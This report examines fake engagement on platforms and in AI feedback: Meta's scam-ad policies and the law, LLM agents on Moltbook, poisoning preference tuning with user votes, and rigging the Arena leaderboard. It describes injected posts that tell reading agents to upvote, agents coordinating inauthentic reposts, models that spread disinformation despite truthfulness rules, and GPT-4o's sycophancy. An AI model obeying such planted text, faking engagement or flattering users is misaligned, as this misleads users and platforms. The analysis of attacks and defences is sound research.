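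Meta banned an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. If Meta chose this threshold by weighing wrongful bans against missed fraud, it treated banning one honest advertiser as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. It charged suspects below the threshold higher prices. This can drive out scammers with small profits, but Meta earns more per ad from those who stay.

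*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* quotes Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, who replied that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He also told Reuters that the 10% estimate was rough and included too much. User reports are an imperfect measure because they can also fall when scams become more convincing or people stop reporting them.

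The documents also show that Meta compared possible fines of up to $1 billion with its income from such ads and concluded that the fines would be far smaller. This is good evidence that revenue influenced Meta's decisions about fraudulent advertisers, but weaker evidence about its decisions on fake likes, which bring Meta no direct payment and can make its recommendations worse.

### Verification firms and their customers

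Advertisers who don't trust a platform's figures can hire another company to check them. Wilbur and Zhu recommended a neutral third party, like the companies that measure television audiences, and Chen gives advertisers similar advice. But large verification firms such as Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify charge mainly by the number of ads they measure, and they also sell services to publishers and platforms. A firm paid by volume doesn't earn more by finding that much of the volume is worthless, though it could lose customers if they discover that it missed obvious bots.

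Adalytics, which works for advertisers, argued in March 2025 that verification firms were missing such bots. DoubleVerify, one of the firms it criticized, called the findings inaccurate and misleading. DoubleVerify said that checks before an ad is bought are only one stage, and that it later removes known bots from the counts used for billing. It sued Adalytics for defamation in May 2025.

The disagreement is partly about what the checks are for. If a bot sees an ad and the firm later subtracts the impression from the bill, the advertiser loses no money on it, but the earlier check failed. Someone would have to match each bot visit to a final invoice to find out whether advertisers paid, and the companies that hold the invoices rarely publish them.

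### What the law requires

In the United States, the law deals more directly with people who trade in fake engagement than with the platforms that carry it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, settled a case against Devumi, which had sold fake followers, views and likes. The settlement imposed a $2.5 million judgment on Devumi's chief executive, but the FTC suspended most of it once he had paid $250,000.

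The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials, which took effect in October 2024, made such cases easier to bring. It bans fake reviews, including those written with AI. It also bans buying or selling fake followers, likes and views that misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose, if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule's definition of "fake" covers bots and accounts that don't belong to a real person, so a seller couldn't escape it by replacing scripts with language-model agents. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

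The rule generally doesn't make a website liable just for hosting other people's fake reviews. Section 230, a 1996 law, also shields American platforms from many claims over content that others provide. Courts are now considering how far that protection covers scam ads. In MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 does not give Meta the sweeping immunity it wants. In MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026), Meta argues that its terms of service never promised to keep all misleading content from users, which it calls impossible.

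Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company helped create scam ads and profited from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The first allegation matters because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create.

Advertisers can also sue over their bills. In 2006, Google agreed to pay $90 million to settle the Lane's Gifts case, which led to Tuzhilin's review of its filters. The settlement shows that undetected fakes can cost a network money even if advertisers don't lower their bids, though it doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong.

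The European Union puts more of the duty on platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce certain risks to society, and consider how fake accounts and automated manipulation contribute to them. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, so the auditor depends on the company it checks, much as a verification firm does. A platform near the threshold has a reason to leave bots out of its user count, even though including them would make it look larger to investors.

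The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. If the $16 billion Meta projected from scams and banned goods was 10% of its revenue, the maximum fine would be about $9.6 billion, which is less than that income but far more than the fines Meta expected. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, including coordinated manipulation of its recommendations. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because X sold blue ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts. That fine was for misleading users about which accounts were authentic, not for failing to remove fake likes or views.

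## Language-model agents on networks ranked by engagement

Suppose a musician with a language-model agent wants more streams. The musician might tell the agent to open 50 accounts and play the album on all of them. Or the musician might ask only for more streams, and the agent might decide that fake accounts are the quickest way to get them. Or perhaps nobody mentions streams, but the agent has standing instructions to visit the site every half hour and take part, so it plays and likes songs without preferring them.

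The remedy for fake engagement depends on its cause, even though the ranking system receives similar clicks and likes in each case. If a person orders the fake engagement, the platform can ban or sue that person. If an agent fakes engagement without being told to, its developer has to fix the agent. If a standing instruction leads an agent to give empty likes, rewriting the instruction may stop them.

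The evidence is uneven. Several teams have measured what happens when people direct automated accounts to fake engagement on live platforms. The evidence that agents start faking engagement on their own to meet an engagement goal is partial and comes from simulations. Agents without such a goal produce a lot of empty engagement, but most of it is fake only in a loose sense, because nobody meant it to move a metric.

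### Four accounts and a flood of comments

Most of the field evidence comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and that Meta later bought. It works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on posts and vote on them, and the votes an agent receives add up to its karma. An agent's owner usually runs it with a program called OpenClaw, describes its personality in a text file and lets it visit Moltbook on a schedule. People are supposed to read but not post.

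*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of 405,707 comments (32%) in Moltbook's first two weeks. They posted almost all of theirs on February 5. When more than one of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so a single script was probably running them. On average, they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters, and nearly all the posts they chose had fewer than ten upvotes. The operator may have chosen such posts because early comments on a new post are easy to see.

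These accounts were harder to identify by their text than by their timing. On average, comments from one of these accounts were less similar to each other than comments from an ordinary account (0.157 against 0.258, where identical comments score 1), so a detector that looked for repetitive writing would have missed them.

The 32% is a share of the comments Li collected and may differ from the share on the whole site. Moltbook's own counts came to 3.86 million comments over the two weeks, and Li's 131,399 are about 3% of that. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a separate archive, in which the same four accounts wrote 28% of the comments. It lists 19,975 comments by one of them, SlimeZone, while Li has 14,136, so Li's collection evidently has gaps.

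The four accounts' share fell to 0.5% in the days up to February 10. Li attributes the drop to action by the platform, but the operator may have just stopped after a day. Li also collected the later comments mainly from busy posts, so the sample could have missed accounts that commented mostly on quiet ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that a limit of 100 comments a day had been in place since January 31. One of the four accounts still wrote more than 46,000 comments, so Moltbook can't have enforced that limit well.

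### More votes than voters

Three of these accounts also wrote posts with very high scores. Zhang and colleagues list four posts that scored between 585,886 and 730,718 points each, in an archive of only 27,269 agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents at the time, but no more than about 10,000 were active in any 24-hour period. Another post, titled "The Scoreboard is Fake", described a voting bug that an agent could exploit by sending many votes at the same moment.

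The inflated scores seem to have been temporary. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts up to March 9, and none had more than 7,858 upvotes. Moltbook had presumably corrected the scores or removed the posts by then.

All four posts urged agents to break free of human control or used similar rhetoric. Zhang and colleagues found that posts they classed as attacks scored six times as high on average as other posts, and concluded that Moltbook's ranking rewarded such material. If somebody faked the votes, though, the highest scores reflect what the faker wanted to promote rather than what agents liked.

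The same four posts may also exaggerate a finding about cryptocurrency. Posts with cryptocurrency terms averaged a score of 34.3, compared with 96.3 for other posts, but drew more comments (4.5 against 3.4). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as some resistance from voters, combined with comment counts that bots may have inflated. But the four top posts have about 2.8 million points in total. If none of them contained a cryptocurrency term, leaving them out would lower the other posts' average to about 51. The keyword search also picked up "molt", which is part of the site's name and appears in 44,094 posts. Cryptocurrency posts probably did score lower, but by much less than the averages suggest.

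### How many agents acted on their own

On a site where every account is supposed to be a program, looking for bots makes little sense. Li instead tried to separate agents that kept to their schedule from agents that people were prompting, using the gaps between each agent's posts:

variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

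Li used an outage in early February to check this. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and those actively using them were likely to do so first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The 15.3% is still probably too low, because agents decide at each visit whether to post. An agent that visits every four hours and posts at random on half of its visits scores about 0.71, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them to score below 0.5. Moltbook also changed the schedule on February 5, from every few hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five more would score about 1.2, which counts as human-influenced even though no human had intervened.

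Irregular timing can also come from scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and one agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second. These figures include comments, which Li left out, but no person could type that fast. Li's method can identify some agents that keep to a schedule, but the other accounts could be people, scripts or agents that act less regularly.

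It is just as hard to tell how many people were behind the agents. Li cites researchers at the security company Wiz, who found an exposed database in which about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched agents to 106,916 accounts on X, nearly all of them linked to only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The matches don't show this, because one person can hold many X accounts. Sellers offered X accounts for little more than a euro cent each in 2025, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had no profile picture or description of their own.

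Other signs point to shared control. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of agents showed at least one sign of coordination, such as duplicate posts, matching hours of activity or numbered names. One family of names had 141 numbered variants. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted 2,411 copies of the same command to create a cryptocurrency token. The 13.7% also includes agents that replied to their own posts, which is weak evidence of coordination, so the share that belonged to organized groups may be lower.

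### Language-model accounts on X's live feed

Moltbook had weak security and few human users, so it provides little evidence of how agents would fare on an established platform. The best evidence comes from auditors who used agents to study X. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days in November 2024, just after the American presidential election.

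Each account had one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political attitudes. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Its instructions were to choose something other than "ignore" for at least one in every five posts. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts, or about 180 each, so they should have taken around 40,000 actions if the model followed this instruction. Some of these were likes and follows that reflected no real interest, though the auditors wanted to observe the feed, not to promote anything.

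Half of the sessions used X's ranked For You feed and half used the chronological Following feed. The ranked feed contained more posts that were toxic, polarizing, political or right-leaning than the chronological feed did. Both left-leaning and right-leaning personas saw more right-leaning posts in the ranked feed, but right-leaning personas also saw fewer left-leaning posts.

The differences between personas suggest that X learned from what the accounts did. The audit can't show how much of this came from the likes, because each account had chosen people to follow before the test began and there was no comparison group of accounts that liked nothing. Morosini and colleagues also measured only what their own accounts saw. A few dozen likes per account, spread over many posts, would hardly change what other people saw, whereas a seller of fake engagement would have all 1,120 accounts like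 the same few new posts.

The audit shows that a language model could make the decisions for more than a thousand accounts on a large platform for several weeks. There is less evidence that commercial sellers run accounts this way. The Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer found used ChatGPT mainly to write posts, and the NATO centre's purchases don't show what was running the accounts.

### Agents with a goal but no method

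*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a small social network with ten campaign agents and 40 ordinary agents, half of whom were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. Unlike the auditors' agents, which were instructed to like and follow, they could choose how to pursue their goal. They could post, comment, repost and follow, but nobody told them how to coordinate.

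The simulation had three versions. In the simplest, each campaign agent was told the goal but not who its teammates were. In the second, it was also told their names. In the third, the ten agents also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent ranked. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds per run.

The campaign agents coordinated more closely as they learned more about one another. They followed and answered each other more often, reposted the same posts, and got the hashtag adopted sooner. Knowing their teammates' names produced almost as much coordination as the group discussions. An operator might therefore need to give agents little more than a goal and a list of their teammates.

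The agents reposted teammates' messages to spread a hashtag, which is fake engagement, and they came up with this without step-by-step instructions. However, their prompts cast them as operators of an influence campaign, and language models' training data presumably includes many descriptions of how such campaigns work. A marketing agent asked to get more views has no such role. Each simulated agent also had only one account and a short list of possible actions, so it never had to decide whether to open fake accounts or buy likes. A live platform might also detect their coordination, since systems such as CopyCatch and SynchroTrap look for accounts that act on the same targets at the same time.

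In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences by selling products, gaining votes or writing popular social media posts. In the social media test, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The models in that experiment produced bait. The simulated audience responded to what the posts said, and no model invented an account or a vote. Because these models ignored a rule against falsehoods, it is more plausible that an agent under pressure to raise engagement would ignore a rule against fake engagement. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would create fake accounts if it could.

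### Engagement without a goal

Many of Moltbook's agents had no engagement target. They regularly downloaded a checklist from the site and followed it, which meant looking at the feed and possibly commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post typically arrived after 55 seconds. The software they used to classify comments found that 64.6% had no argumentative connection to the posts they answered. In the archive that Zhang and colleagues used, about half of all comments were exact copies of other comments, and one text appeared 10,637 times.

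Some of this came from organized floods, but much of it may have come from agents that were working through their checklist and raised comment counts without trying to.

Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. A drop this large suggests that agents made many of the earlier posts only because of the old instructions, though only four days of data follow the change and other causes are possible.

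Agents can also vote because a stranger's text tells them to. In *When Agents Talk*, Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026) found posts that imitated system messages and told any agent reading them to upvote or follow an account. Two accounts, probably under one operator, published 1,884 such posts on January 31. They also published 5,295 posts offering "Karma for Karma", 4,999 of them within one minute, which suggests they used a script.

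When an agent obeys such a post, the post's writer wants to move a metric, but the agent and its owner don't. Cheong and colleagues did not measure how many agents obeyed. Zhang and colleagues classified the replies to a broader set of attack posts and found that 4.9% complied and 7.5% warned others or reported the attack, but these figures don't show how many agents voted. If the method worked on a platform for people, it could be cheaper than buying accounts. The votes would come from genuine users' accounts, with real histories and no link to the attacker, so several of the usual signs of a fake would be missing.

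### What a recommender can learn from agents

Recommender systems rely on users having tastes that their past behaviour reveals. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tested whether this holds for LLM agents, using ten weeks of Moltbook data covering 175,021 agents. (Daming Li, the first author, is not the Li of the timing study.) They kept the 79,643 agents with at least five posts or comments and trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks. They then used each method to predict ten submolts that an agent had not yet used but would post or comment in during the tenth week.

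The table shows the average share of an agent's new submolts that appeared among the ten recommendations. The last column gives this share for the five methods that the researchers also tested with an agent's activity weighted by the karma it had earned.

| Method | What it relies on | Share found | With karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item co-occurrence | Which submolts the same agents use | 2.4% | 5.6% |
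| Graph-based | Links between agents and submolts | 2.4% | – |
| Popularity | Total activity in each submolt | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Sequential | Order of an agent's past activity | 2.3% | – |
| Learned profile | Numbers that summarize each agent's tastes | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Similar agents | What agents with similar histories use | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Profile plus text | Learned profile and the content of posts | 1.3% | 3.8% |
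| Text only | Similarity to the agent's own posts | 0.6% | – |
| Random | Nothing | 0.0% | – |

The differences among the top four methods were too small to be meaningful, so a list of the most popular submolts did about as well as any other method. Methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse. Lack of data doesn't fully explain this, because even among agents with at least 100 recorded actions, the learned profile found 0.24% of new submolts, while item co-occurrence found 0.84%.

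The agents' descriptions of themselves were a poor guide to where they posted. A typical description was only 33 characters long, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their description.

The test may understate how much agents differ. It counted only submolts that were new to an agent, so returning to the same chess forum every day did not count as evidence of an interest in chess. The graph-based method also learns a set of numbers for each agent, and it performed as well as the popularity method, so whether a method uses user profiles does not fully explain the results.

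Moltbook's design also favoured popularity. Every posting example in its instructions used the "general" submolt, which received 63% of all posts. The agents may have been following the example rather than expressing a shared preference.

### Whether karma measures quality

Using karma made the popularity and co-occurrence methods more than twice as accurate, which seems to conflict with Zerhoudi and colleagues' view that votes on Moltbook carried no signal. They found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Longer posts hardly did better than short ones (a correlation of 0.063, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The five agents with the most karma averaged only ten posts each.

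Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, reached the opposite conclusion from 3,050 posts. An agent's follower count correlated more strongly with its karma (0.43) than with the number of posts it had written (0.25). They argue that agents follow others with a record of reliable contributions and filter out noise.

A correlation of 0.43 means that karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in followers. Having many followers could also raise an agent's karma, because more readers might vote for it. Ting and colleagues did not check whether high-karma agents wrote better posts, so their data can't show that karma rewards reliability.

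Zerhoudi and colleagues had far more data, with 108,490 agent profiles, and found a correlation between karma and followers of only 0.001. However, a few accounts with huge karma and few followers can pull the correlation towards zero, so karma and followers may still be related among ordinary agents. Their test of quality was also weak, since a long post isn't necessarily a good one. They attribute the shortage of votes partly to the checklist, which didn't include upvoting until about March 1. After that change, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share for posts fell slightly. The missing instruction therefore explains little of the shortage, at least over the four days they could observe.

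The recommendation test could reconcile some of these findings. Li and colleagues gave no weight to an agent's activity in a submolt where it had earned no karma. This would remove a lot of spam, which could explain why their predictions improved. Votes on Moltbook seem to have helped separate posts that other agents noticed from posts they ignored. None of the three teams has shown that votes picked out the better posts among those that agents noticed, and the 730,000-point scores show how badly votes could fail when somebody attacked them. Zerhoudi and colleagues are closer to the truth about quality, but they go too far in saying that votes carried no signal.

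### When agents and people share a platform

Li and colleagues warn that agents could make recommendations worse for people if a platform trains on data from both without distinguishing them. They inferred this, since their data contained no human users, but it is plausible given how collaborative filtering works.

Suppose 200 of the people who post in a gardening forum also post in a cooking forum, and 100 also post in a general forum. A system that counts shared users recommends the cooking forum to other gardeners. Then 300 agents join the gardening forum, of which 150 also post in the general forum and 10 in the cooking forum. The general forum now has 250 shared users and the cooking forum has 210, so gardeners see the general forum first. As with the shopping agents that compared kettles, nobody has faked anything. Adjusting for the general forum's popularity or leaving out accounts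 the platform knows are agents would reduce the error.

The size of the effect would depend on how people set up their agents. Moltbook's agents mostly had one-line descriptions and a shared checklist. An agent that shops or reads for its owner would pick up some of the owner's tastes, and the agents in the X audit had detailed personas to guide each like. A faker who wants to push a song to jazz fans has good reason to write such a persona, much as Gu and colleagues did in their offline shilling attacks. Carelessly configured agents would tend to push everyone towards whatever is already popular. Fakes with carefully written personas could change recommendations for the group they imitate.

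## Fake feedback to language models, leaderboards and shopping agents

Many chatbot answers come with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the ratings to train the next version of the model. Public leaderboards rank language models by visitors' votes, and AI shopping agents read reviews before they recommend a product. Someone could fake the feedback in each case, but nearly all the evidence on the effects comes from simulations.

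### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it on examples of good answers. The model then writes responses to prompts, software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

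When the scores come from people's ratings, this is preference tuning, which means adjusting a language model so that responses people rated well become more likely. Some methods learn directly from the votes and track how far the model has moved on each response:

shift = log(probability of the response now ÷ probability before tuning)

If a response becomes twice as likely, the shift is log 2, or about 0.69. A thumbs-up raises the shift and a thumbs-down lowers it. The KTO method learns from single votes like these, while the DPO method learns from pairs of responses where somebody preferred one to the other.

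A click on a product in an online shop changes that product's click-through rate by an amount that anyone with the data can calculate. The effects of a vote on a chatbot's answer are hard to predict, because the vote changes a model that answers everybody and can affect its responses to questions the voter never asked. Voters also have more control over what they reward than shoppers do, since the shop chooses which products to show, while a chatbot's user writes the prompt and can steer the model towards a particular response.

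Votes also take effect more slowly than clicks, which can change a ranking within minutes. A vote does nothing until the developer next trains the model, which leaves time to check it. But fake votes are harder to remove after training, because the developer has to return to an earlier version of the model or train it again, while a shop can subtract a fake click from a count.

### Teaching a small model falsehoods with votes

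*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, tested what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and votes, without writing the model's responses or editing its training data. The user first gets the model to produce a true statement about half the time and a false one the other half, then votes for the false statement and against the true one. The model has to give the false statement only some of the time, because a user can't reward a response the model never gives, and training has little left to change if the model always gives it.

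GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of trials, so the first step works on a strong commercial model. For training on the votes, the researchers used two open models instead of GPT-5. Each has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the main results are for one of them, Zephyr. Of the 2,000 rated examples in the standard test, 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

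In one set of runs, the researchers put the false answers straight into the training data, which requires access that no ordinary user has. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open ones. These runs show that preference tuning can change a model's factual answers as well as its tone.

The next table shows the results with ordinary access, using KTO.

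| What the votes promoted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 5% | 51% or 65% | No effect in standard test |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect in standard test |
| Insecure program code | Not given | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. The 51% means the model's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about chance. The rate of false answers reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question that other users would later ask. The 53% for insecure code is hard to interpret without a starting rate. The open-ended result is more worrying because the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote.

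Planting false facts and news worked much less well on open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had no effect on these answers, and poisoning 5,000 of 10,000 got the false content into only 16% of them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept something new.

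The training method seems to matter more than the paper acknowledges. It calls the DPO results comparable, but reports 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. It is unclear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase, but either would be far below the KTO results.

The attack barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge. A developer who watched only that score would miss the attack.

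### The share of fake votes and their number

Ten percent is a large share for one attacker. If a developer trained on a million votes, the attacker would need to supply about 100,000 of them. A small company that trains on a few thousand votes would be much easier to attack.

Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When they mixed 100 fake-news examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, about 1% of the total, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They also cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples however large the training set is.

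Their explanation is that the poisoned votes push the model in one direction, while the ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. The new kettle was easy to promote for the same reason. But the argument is limited because nobody in the experiment was voting honestly on the same question. On a real service, many people ask about the stock market and could vote against a false headline, while few would correct a false claim about an obscure company. The number of genuine votes on the same subject probably matters more than the total.

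The open-ended tests can't settle the question, because the number and the share of poisoned examples rose together in the only test that had an effect on facts. A hundred votes in a million would also be only 0.01% of the data, a hundredth of the share in the 1% test.

The researchers constructed the rated examples themselves rather than submitting votes to a live service. A provider could limit how many votes it uses from each account or discard votes on strange prompts. The study makes it plausible that, without such safeguards, a few hundred votes could change how a model handles a rarely discussed subject, such as an obscure piece of software.

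Genuine feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback that people write during a conversation, such as "great job", in two collections of real chats. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and some did so to coax it into further harmful answers. These users probably gave no thought to training, but training a model on their praise would still reward the harmful answers.

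### How ratings helped to make GPT-4o a flatterer

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

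The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

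Because nobody had attacked the model, the episode is good evidence that ordinary users' ratings can help push a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, since the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested the new model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

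The ratings helped train the model and then helped it pass the test, so fake votes could distort both stages in the same way. Each fake vote would count for more in a small test than in training, but the faker's accounts would have to be among those OpenAI selected for the test.

### Turning votes into a leaderboard

The best-known public ranking of language models is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, receives responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking.

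Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. On the scale it uses,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means A should win 64% of the votes between the two, and a lead of two points means 50.3%. Software finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes.

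Someone who wants to promote a model with fake votes must first work out which response that model wrote. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple software to recognize models by the words in their responses. With well-chosen prompts, it identified most of the models they tested more than 95% of the time. They then simulated an attack on a copy of Arena's records containing about 1.7 million votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

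| Change in the target's rank | Fake votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 4th down to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include one-place moves that took 1,236 and 3,125. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the models and on how many votes each already has. The attacker also had to submit about 65 prompts for every vote, because the simulation chose two of about 130 models at random for each prompt.

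*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other prompts as well. If model B is just ahead of the target, a loss to any model lowers B's rating. Almost every vote affects the target's position slightly, because the software fits all the ratings together. The attacker therefore tried to recognize both models every time and voted for whichever result would help the target most.

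With 20,000 fake votes, this method raised six target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four places for an attacker who voted only in the target's own contests. The target models ranked about 92nd out of 129 on average. Min and colleagues say hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but their main tests used 20,000. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by at most about one place.

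Neither team rigged the live leaderboard, but Min and colleagues did test their software on real responses from Arena. It correctly identified 22 to 30 of every 30.

### Defences against rigged votes

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the recognition software. Arena already had bot detection and limited how often people could vote, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, another bot check.

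Limiting prompts per account may add little to the cost. If each account could submit 100 prompts, the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second place to first would require 450 accounts. At 10 cents each, roughly the price of a verification code for X, the accounts would cost $45.

If the site refused to count votes on repeated prompts, an attack would cost more, because the attacker would have to find new prompts and train the software to recognize the responses. Huang and colleagues put this at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. If the site checked only prompts that had received a vote, however, the attacker could reuse the others and pay about $1,500.

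A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random when the target is absent, but not one who votes according to the public ranking in those contests. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the public slightly incorrect ratings and looking for voters who follow the errors. Larger errors catch more attackers but make the leaderboard less useful to honest readers.

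Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards unlikely results, such as a win for a model with less than a 30% chance of winning. Their attacker still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten with a much looser filter. The filter also discards honest votes. If model A beats model B in 75% of honest votes, the filter removes every vote for B, and A appears to win every time.

### What Arena looks like now

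Scores at the top of the leaderboard are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,507 in early September, with a margin of error of 5 points and 27,189 votes. The second-place model had 1,505. By the week of November 16 to 22, Gemini 4 models held the top three places, and the models from seventh to tenth were within two points of one another, according to the November edition.

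For a model with 27,189 votes against equally strong opponents, about 160 fake wins would raise the rating by two points. That could move it from tenth to seventh if the attacker got past Arena's checks. IT之家 treats differences within the margin of error as ties, so a careful reader would ignore the change, but a company could still advertise it. A newly listed model would be easier to move because it has fewer votes. Arena also shows the best models more often than others, so an attacker promoting one of them would waste fewer prompts.

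In the January 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, Arena said it knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard. The main public dispute since then has concerned private testing. The programmer Simon Willison quotes researchers who learned that a few companies had tested several versions of a model on the site before release. If a company tests ten equally good versions with a margin of error of 5 points and publishes only the best score, luck alone will raise that score by about 4 points on average, even without fake votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies must now confirm that the version they test is identical to the one they plan to release. This prevents a company from publishing one model's score for another, but it doesn't remove the advantage of picking the luckiest version.

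*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena's customers include companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a conflict of interest like that of advertising verification firms. But those customers pay for honest users' opinions, so Arena has a strong reason to keep fake votes out.

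### Reviews that shopping agents read

When somebody asks an AI agent to find a good kettle, the agent searches a shop, reads the descriptions and reviews of the kettles it finds, and ranks them. Sellers already buy reviews to persuade human customers, and the same reviews could persuade agents.

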